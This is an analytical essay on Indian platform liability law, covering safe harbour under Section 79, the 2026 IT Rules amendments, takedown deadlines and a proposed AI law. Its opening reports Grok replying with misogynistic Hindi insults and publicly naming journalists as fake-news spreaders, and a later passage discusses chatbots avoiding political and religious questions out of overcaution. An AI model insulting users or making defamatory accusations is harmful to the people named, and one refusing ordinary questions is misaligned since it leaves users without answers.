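Grok's text replies had already caused a dispute in India in 2025. In March, an X user asked it to list his ten best "mutuals", accounts that follow each other, and swore at it when it was slow. Grok supplied the list along with misogynistic insults in Hindi, according to the BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India*. Other users asked about politics, and it told them that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi was more honest than Modi. It also named people it called the top spreaders of fake news, including the editor of the news agency ANI, according to The News Minute's *AI vs BJP*.

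Officials held informal talks with X, and their views on liability varied. ThePrint's *X may be held responsible for Grok generated content* reports that one government source thought X was "prima facie" responsible, but called this a personal view that lawyers still had to examine. *X in India* (Waghre, 2025) cites a Times of India report that users whose questions drew inflammatory replies might face criminal action. Musk took a similar position ten months later.

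Pahwa commented on these replies at the time, but not on who was liable for them. He told the BBC that the discussion was "overblown" and that AI was "garbage in, garbage out", so a chatbot trained on X would pick up X's tone. He told The News Minute that relying on AI for facts was "foolish".

His 2026 argument would still cover the replies, because Grok posted them publicly and no user had to circulate a screenshot. Grok's owner would be liable for any that were unlawful. Calling one politician more honest than another is opinion and would be hard to punish. The list of fake-news spreaders is riskier, because the journalists it named could sue for defamation over the accusation of professional misconduct. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh's theory would help the company little there, because a question about who spreads the most fake news is written only to get an answer, whereas a user who tags Grok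 under someone's post to ask whether it is true is at least asking about an existing record.

A publisher rule would also give xAI a reason to make Grok avoid sensitive questions. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India, controversy over content* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini were already avoiding questions about religion, politics and politicians because of Indian sensitivities. Pahwa would hold Grok responsible only for illegal content, but his argument about platforms implies that this limit would not stop xAI from being overcautious.

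## Plans to rewrite safe harbour: the Digital India Act, the 2026 rules and an AI law

On 9 March 2023, while consulting on a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act, Rajeev Chandrasekhar questioned whether India should have safe harbour at all. Almost a year later, he accused Google of breaking the law.

### The Digital India Act

According to Scroll's *Centre is reviewing ‘safe harbour’ protections under Digital India Bill* (2023), Chandrasekhar said that platforms had "morphed into multiple types of participants" since the 2000s and needed different rules. He listed online shops, digital media, search engines, gaming platforms, large social networks and fact-checking portals, but not AI services, although ChatGPT had been open to the public for three months.

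He asked "who should be entitled for safe harbour" and whether the government should be "playing the arbiter" between platforms and people aggrieved by what they carry. The second question suggests a smaller role for the state, since without safe harbour the aggrieved could sue. But the plan reported in September 2023 gave the state a larger role. MediaNama summarised a report that the government would issue licences for safe harbour, which companies now have by default. Digital Watch's *Indian government proposes stricter rules for internet companies’ legal protections* describes a draft that would grant immunity on a "case-to-case basis".

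A company claims the Section 79 exemption when someone sues or prosecutes it, and a court decides whether it met the conditions. A licensing scheme would require the company to satisfy the government in advance. A platform that wanted to contest a takedown order would be arguing with the body that licensed it. Licensing would also have let the government grant or refuse a chatbot immunity without settling whether its company was an intermediary. Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation objected in March 2023 that intermediaries should qualify by definition, and that the country first needed to agree on which harms it was trying to prevent.

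The bill's formal status is unclear. In June 2024 Index on Censorship's *Looking forward* (2024) still placed the Act "on the horizon", and in November 2026 officials were discussing amendments to the IT Act, so that Act had not yet been replaced. News searches found no statement by Pahwa on the bill. MediaNama, which he edits, covered it often, but other journalists wrote those reports, so they don't show what he thought.

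### The February amendment

Meanwhile MeitY kept changing the conditions of safe harbour through the IT Rules, which it can amend without a new Act. In April 2026 Pahwa counted seven amendments since 2021.

The ministry notified the latest of these on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later. According to Outlook India, intermediaries must use technical measures to stop unlawful AI-generated content, and must label lawful AI content and attach traceable metadata. They must also stop users from "creating, generating, modifying or disseminating" synthetic material that breaks any law. Most of those verbs describe what people do with an image generator, so the ministry evidently expects companies that run generators to count as intermediaries. But the penalty it stresses, as in its notice to X about Grok, is losing safe harbour, which these companies may not have in the first place.

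The amendment also cut the time for removing unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described this as a new draft on 6 August. That was probably a mistake, because the measures it lists match February's, and the ministry says in a statement embedded in the article that the rules "have mandated" labelling.

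Pahwa's account of the deadline varies. He told The Wire that it had fallen from 36 hours to three, which matches the ministry's statement, but an edited transcript of a Frontline webinar (2026) quotes him as saying "14 days to 36 hours". He also told The Wire that the new deadline applied to blocking orders under Section 69A, but those orders have separate rules, dating from 2009, and the deadline in the IT Rules applies to takedown orders. Both transcripts refer to takedown orders as "79A" orders, but Section 79A deals with examiners of electronic evidence. He clearly means Section 79(3)(b). *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) reports that officials have used that section to make Meta and X remove posts.

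Pahwa also objected to the ten days that platforms got to comply. He called the labelling rules "a major product shift" and said MediaNama had checked and found that no platform had implemented them. The ministry's top civil servant had reportedly told companies that they should have started preparing when the draft came out. Pahwa took this as proof that the ministry had decided the outcome before the consultation. If he is right about the platforms, all of them were failing a condition of safe harbour in April and were relying on nobody raising it.

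### The March draft

On 30 March MeitY proposed more changes and allowed 15 days for comments. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, which regulates television news, would gain power over what ordinary users post about current affairs. Pahwa said its orders currently have to go through MeitY. A committee of officials from several departments could also act against content without waiting for a complaint. He saw this as a revival of the government's fact-check unit, which the Bombay High Court had struck down as unconstitutional in 2024.

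The 2026 draft would make the ministry's advisories binding, and of the proposed changes this would affect AI services most directly. Lawyers had questioned whether MeitY had any statutory power to issue its March 2024 advisory on AI models. Under the draft, a company that ignored such an advisory could lose any safe harbour it had. A company that obeyed at once might take a product off the market before the ministry withdrew the advisory, as it soon did in 2024.

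Pahwa objects that advisories would bypass Parliament, which he says has to approve rules. In fact, rules take effect without a vote under the IT Act, although the government must lay them before both Houses, which can modify or annul them. Pahwa also said he had heard no criticism of the IT Rules from the parliamentary committee that is supposed to examine them. Advisories would not receive even this limited parliamentary scrutiny.

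The draft can also be challenged under the IT Act itself. Section 79(2)(c) requires intermediaries to observe guidelines that the government may "prescribe", which in the Act means prescribe by rules. The ministry could answer that a rule requiring platforms to follow its advisories is enough. But such a rule would bind platforms to documents that officials have not yet written, and would arguably let the ministry use advisories to impose requirements that Parliament told it to set by rules.

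It is uncertain whether the ministry adopted the draft. Officials told Pahwa and others at a meeting that they would extend the deadline for comments. In late July, a minister described the changes to the IT Rules in Parliament. Reports of his answer mentioned only the February amendment, which suggests the March draft was still pending.

### Why platforms comply without checking

Pahwa thinks that judging each amendment separately misses how they work together. He and the lawyer Apar Gupta have described the whole as an "infrastructure for censorship". Its newest part is the Sahyog portal, which he calls "a kind of a hotline". By his count it connects seven central agencies and 33 states with about 70 companies. (India has only 28 states, so the figure must include union territories.)

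Suppose a resident posts that a municipal engineer took a bribe to approve a housing society's new lift, and a state agency orders the platform to remove the post. Checking the accusation could take weeks, but the platform has three hours to comply. It already has more to lose by keeping a doubtful post than by deleting it, and the resident may never learn which agency ordered the removal.

The three-hour deadline makes the threat of liability more effective. Ignoring a takedown order does not make a lawful post unlawful, so a platform that is sure a post is lawful has little to fear from a later lawsuit. But it needs time to become sure. A lawyer can recognise a joke about the prime minister within three hours, but the bribery accusation will still be in doubt at the deadline. A longer deadline would help only if the company used the extra time to assess the post.

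To show the scale of the problem, Pahwa cites a filing by X in the Karnataka High Court, which he says reported 29,000 orders in six months, or about 160 a day. Spread evenly around the clock, that would be 20 orders every three hours. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, X would need ten people working eight-hour shifts every day. That is more than the "skeletal team" Pahwa says X keeps in India, but a company of X's size could hire them, so the lack of capacity is partly X's choice.

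The figure shows that X received a great many orders, but not that it stopped reading them. Pahwa does not say which six months the figure covers, and if they came before the court's judgment of September 2025, X was still working to the 36-hour deadline. He also does not say how many orders X obeyed, or how many concerned fraud or sexual images that almost everyone would want removed.

Pahwa bases that on what people at the companies have told him and on a comparison with 2021, when Twitter contested orders against journalists and the magazine *The Caravan*. He says Twitter could do this because it did not have to comply immediately. The deadlines have changed since then, but so has the company's owner. His remark that "nobody fights back" also needs qualifying, because X went to court over Sahyog. Both can be true if X obeys most individual orders while it challenges the system that delivers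 them.

Pahwa is most critical of orders that block whole accounts. He argues that one unlawful post does not prove a pattern, and that blocking the account removes the user's earlier lawful posts and prevents future ones. Two X users got their accounts restored by going to court, but he considers litigation too slow and expensive for most people. The Bombay High Court took a year to strike down the fact-check unit, and he said the ministry had issued two more sets of rules by then.

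Pahwa wants the government to withdraw the draft and dismantle the system behind it. An example he gave from Kuwait points to a smaller remedy. In 2014, a blocked page there showed which ministry was responsible and how to challenge the decision. Giving users such a notice would not give the platform more time, but it would alert the person with the strongest reason to object. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court expected the government to hear identifiable users before blocking their posts, and Pahwa says this has never happened.

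### Fast removal for intimate images

Short deadlines are easiest to defend for pictures like those Grok made in January 2026, which strangers can copy within minutes. Pahwa makes an exception for clear cases such as non-consensual sexual imagery (The Wire's transcript prints "secular" for "sexual"), and this covers the Grok pictures. He said that after an order of this kind "the entire machinery must act fast".

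The exception answers the argument from speed well, because the harm done by intimate images justifies a short deadline for them but not for every government order. The New Indian Express reports a two-hour limit, down from 24, for complaints about nudity or impersonation. If this limit also comes from the February amendment, it is closer to what Pahwa wants than the three-hour rule is, since the complaint does not have to come from the state.

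His exception is harder to apply than he suggests. A platform can see that a picture is sexual but not whether the person in it agreed to publication, so it would have to take the complainant's word. That may be acceptable, because the platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake but can't recall copies of one it left up. "Deepfake" would be a worse boundary than "sexual", because an AI video of the prime minister dancing, made without his consent, is a deepfake but may also be political satire.

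Pahwa was not entirely consistent about the boundary. When the interviewer asked whether fake news, trolling and hate speech should come down immediately, he answered "Yes, absolutely" before turning to intimate images, although fake news is seldom a clear case. Earlier, he had listed violence against women and children among the "ruses" that governments use to justify broad powers, while accepting that some of these concerns are legitimate. An exception for intimate images could also grow into a broad power unless the law defined it narrowly, and he did not propose a definition.

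### The November plan to end immunity for ranking

The question from the Digital India consultation came up again in November 2026. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) quotes a senior official who thought safe harbour needed "a relook" for any social network that uses algorithms to rank, place, promote or suppress users' posts. Only services that carry messages between users without interfering would keep the existing protection. The talks were preliminary, and the change would require an amendment to the IT Act. *India May Scrap Safe Harbour for Social Media Platforms* (Raj, 2026) also reports that the government had not made a final decision.

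The official's wording would cover nearly every large social network. The word "suppress" would also conflict with the February amendment, which requires platforms to use automated tools against unlawful AI content as a condition of safe harbour. A network that did so would be using an algorithm to suppress users' posts, and would therefore lose safe harbour. Parliament could avoid this with an exception for removing unlawful material, but the official did not mention one.

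Officials also want people to be able to ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and non-consensual images of themselves. One official told Business Standard that most such removals now require a police complaint or a court order. This is misleading for intimate images, because the IT Rules already require platforms to act on a complaint from the person shown. The proposal would make more difference for deepfakes that are neither sexual nor impersonation, the category in which satire is also most at risk.

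Pahwa does not appear to have commented on the plan. It conflicts with his September 2024 column, in which he acknowledged that platforms prioritise content but still favoured keeping safe harbour for them.

### The AI law

On 29 July 2026 the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked the government whether chatbots are intermediaries. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that a service's status depends on its nature and functions. Tewari also asked whether the government would issue separate guidelines for AI systems that help people reach third-party content and those that generate their own, a distinction close to the one Pahwa draws between carriers and publishers. The only answer to this that *AI Safe Harbour Rules* reports is that any new measures the government considered necessary would follow the usual legislative procedures.

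Prasada's answer is compatible with the statute but leaves open which functions count. A chatbot may quote a court record, summarise a news article and invent an accusation in one reply. If intermediary status applies to the whole service, the company is an intermediary for all three or for none. Because the statute defines intermediaries record by record, a court might be able to decide the company's status separately for each.

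By then the government was considering a new law. Outlook Business, citing Business Standard and The Indian Express, says officials were looking for gaps in the IT Act and examining whether AI companies should have the same immunity as social networks. They were also studying liability for developers of advanced models, ownership of the data that AI systems process, and AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It quotes one executive, Manish Mohta of Learningspiral.ai, who wanted liability to be "proportionate and shared" among those involved.

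Section 79 would be harder to apply to agents than to chatbots. If a resident's agent emails the whole housing society to accuse the treasurer of theft, the company has sent a message on someone else's behalf, much as an email provider does. But its software also wrote the message and may have chosen the recipients, which would count against the company under Section 79(2)(b). If the agent instead pays the repair fund to the wrong contractor, the harm comes from the payment, so an exemption for third-party information is barely relevant.

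The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The paper was to be the basis of a "techno-legal" framework for AI. On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now justified a law, though the government had said a few months earlier that it did not need a cross-sector law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The paper had still not appeared on 6 December. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to the headline of Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

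News searches found no comment by Pahwa on the proposed law. His latest known statement on who should be responsible for an AI system's output is the January article about Grok.
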